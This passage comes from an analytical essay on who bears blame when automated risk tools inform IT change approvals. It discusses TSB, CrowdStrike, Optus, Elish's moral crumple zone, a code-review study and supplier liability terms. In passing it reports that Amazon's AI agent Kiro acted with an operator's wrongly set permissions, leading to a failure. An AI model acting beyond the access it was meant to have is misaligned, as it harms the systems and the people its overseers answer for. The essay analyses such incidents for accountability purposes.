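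The notice imposes a penalty for past conduct and lists no repairs to TSB's approval process. But it shows other executives that the regulator expects them to test a supplier's assurance against recent experience, find out what the supplier checked, and ask again if important work was unfinished when the supplier gave the assurance. The same checks apply to a supplier's claim that its risk model is 90% accurate.

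### Who wrote the accounts

Each account comes from someone with a stake in it or has important gaps. CrowdStrike investigated itself. Amazon published a rebuttal but not its internal report, and the press relied on unnamed employees. Optus's board chose and commissioned its reviewer, although the review was critical of Optus. The TSB notice followed a settlement, so no tribunal tested the regulator's findings against a full defence.

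Penalties inside companies are even harder to trace. University of Sydney (2025) notes that Optus, as a proprietary company, doesn't have to disclose what its executives receive when they leave. According to SBS's *Optus executives step down as triple-zero disaster fallout continues*, two senior executives left after the outage, but Optus's announcement didn't link their departures to it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone lost their job because of the outage.

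The public cases are also a selective sample, because a failure becomes public only when it does enough damage to attract journalists or regulators. Nobody wrote a review of the 15 firewall upgrades that had succeeded in the same programme at Optus, or of the several working updates that CrowdStrike's validator had passed. Case reports can show how a wrong rating led to an outage, but not how often such ratings are wrong or how often reviewers catch the errors.

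Selection may also explain why well-documented cases of approvers misled by an AI risk score are hard to find. Such cases may be rare, or companies may record them as ordinary failed changes. If the ticket doesn't preserve the score the approver saw, even the company may never know whether the score misled the approver.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

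One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and lost control. Control was spread across many people and machines, and airlines and manufacturers had designed a system in which pilots rarely flew by hand until something went wrong. People still looked for the person in charge, and much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

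The approver of a change could easily end up in this position. The ticket has her name on it, but usually not the names of the people who chose the model, set its threshold and decided how many requests she receives. Elish's argument applies in full only if the person nearest the failure is blamed despite having had little control, and the wider system is not blamed. The four cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

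| Case | Person nearest the failure | That person's control | Where the consequences fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The operator whose permissions Kiro used | Unclear; someone else may have set the access | "User error" in Amazon's account; no known penalty |
| CrowdStrike | Whoever released the update | Not public | The company |
| Optus | The engineer who locked the gateway | Little; others had chosen and reviewed the procedure | Staff facing discipline; the company facing a court case |
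| TSB | Staff who carried out the move | Not public | The chief information officer and the bank |

Amazon's explanation comes closest to protecting the technology, because Amazon blamed a user and cleared the product. But the access settings were wrong, and whoever set them may have had considerable control. Nobody can judge whether the blame was fair without knowing who that was.

At Optus, the engineer who locked the gateway had good reason to think the procedure was safe, so blaming that engineer would fit Elish's description well. The people who rated the change and chose the procedure had more control. Optus's employees may take some of the blame, but Schott also criticised the company's risk management and its relationship with Nokia, and the regulator is pursuing the company.

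CrowdStrike's account doesn't fit the crumple zone pattern, since it publicly blames no individual. At TSB, the personal penalty fell on a senior executive who had designed and managed the whole programme. He hardly shielded the bank from the consequences, since its fines came to almost 600 times his. He could still be seen as a crumple zone for the board, whose members relied on a single paragraph from him and paid no fine in the same action.

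The theory is more useful as a warning than as a prediction. It seems most likely to come true when a company writes its own account of a failure and no rule sets out in advance who is responsible for what. British banking has such a rule, and each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator could start from Abarca's own duties instead of searching for the last person to touch the system.

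### The case for naming an approver

A manager could accept Elish's whole argument and still want a named approver on every ticket. If no specific person answers for a change, everyone can assume that someone else has checked it. A named approver has a reason to check the change and the standing to refuse it. Removing the name to protect the approver from unfair blame might leave nobody checking. The accountability experiments described earlier give this argument some support, but less for experienced professionals.

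For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers and found four reasons they feel answerable for the quality of their code: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code, and concern for their reputation. None of these depends on the threat of punishment, so a company that relies mainly on that threat may be overlooking what makes its reviewers careful.

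The researchers then watched groups of engineers in simulated code reviews, first with colleagues and later with a language model. When colleagues reviewed the code, responsibility for it moved from the author to the group. The author explained the code, the reviewers judged it, and each side was accountable to the other. This mutual accountability broke down with a language model, because an engineer cannot be accountable to a machine and the machine cannot be held responsible for its advice.

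Reputation seems the motive most likely to weaken when a language model reviews changes. An engineer may tidy up a change because a respected colleague will read it, but she has less reason to do so for a language model. Pride and personal standards could survive without a human reviewer. This is an inference from interviews and staged sessions with a small number of engineers. The study didn't measure whether they let more faults through when a language model did the reviewing.

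If the inference is right, authors may prepare changes less carefully when an organisation replaces a colleague's review with an AI review. Tests that compare how many planted faults people and software catch would not detect this, because the researchers supply the faults. An organisation could test for it by telling authors, at random, that either a colleague or a model will review their next change, and then comparing the quality of their submissions.

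The four cases also show that naming a responsible person achieves little by itself. At Optus, three peer reviewers didn't notice the missing step. Each may have relied on the other two, although the published accounts don't say so. Abarca signed a statement that he was satisfied with SABIS's confirmation, but signing it didn't prompt him to investigate the confirmation. He had the authority and the staff to ask for more, so the regulator could reasonably hold him accountable for the statement.

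That is also the best way to reconcile Elish with the reply. Naming an approver is fair, and more likely to be useful, when she can see the evidence, has time to read it and can refuse without being penalized. If the manager with forty requests on a Friday afternoon approves the firewall rule that exposes personal data, she should answer for not sending thirty of the requests back until Monday, provided she was free to do so. But if her employer would have marked her down for the delay, putting her name on the ticket mainly protects whoever set that target.

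### What suppliers accept liability for

After a wrong recommendation, the organisation might try to recover its losses from the AI's supplier, but standard contracts make this difficult. In 2025, the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made customers responsible for evaluating the accuracy of its AI services' output and for decisions and actions based on those services. The general customer agreement also limited AWS's total liability to what the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

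Suppose a firm pays £60,000 a year for a change-risk tool under a similar liability limit, and a wrong "low risk" score contributes to an outage that costs £2 million. Even if the firm proved the supplier was at fault, it would recover at most £60,000, or 3% of its loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit, but few suppliers would accept unlimited liability for a score that influences thousands of decisions a year.

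Suppliers can reasonably argue for these terms because they can't see the customer's systems, don't decide how much the approver relies on the score, and would have to charge much more if they insured every change. The argument is weaker for faults that only the supplier could have found, such as an error in the model's training. AWS did accept liability for one such risk by agreeing to defend customers against claims that the output of certain generative AI services infringed intellectual property, but it made no similar promise that its advice would be right.

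Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which a contractual cap might not block. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been negligent.

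A supplier's promise doesn't relieve the customer of its own duties. SABIS was contractually responsible to TSB for its subcontractors' work, but the regulator still fined both the bank and Abarca. It told him that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities and that a well-drafted contract was no substitute for checking the work. Such contracts don't determine what happens to the person who approved the change, because they bind only the two companies. That person's employer decides whether to discipline them, as Optus's chairman did when he announced penalties for staff.
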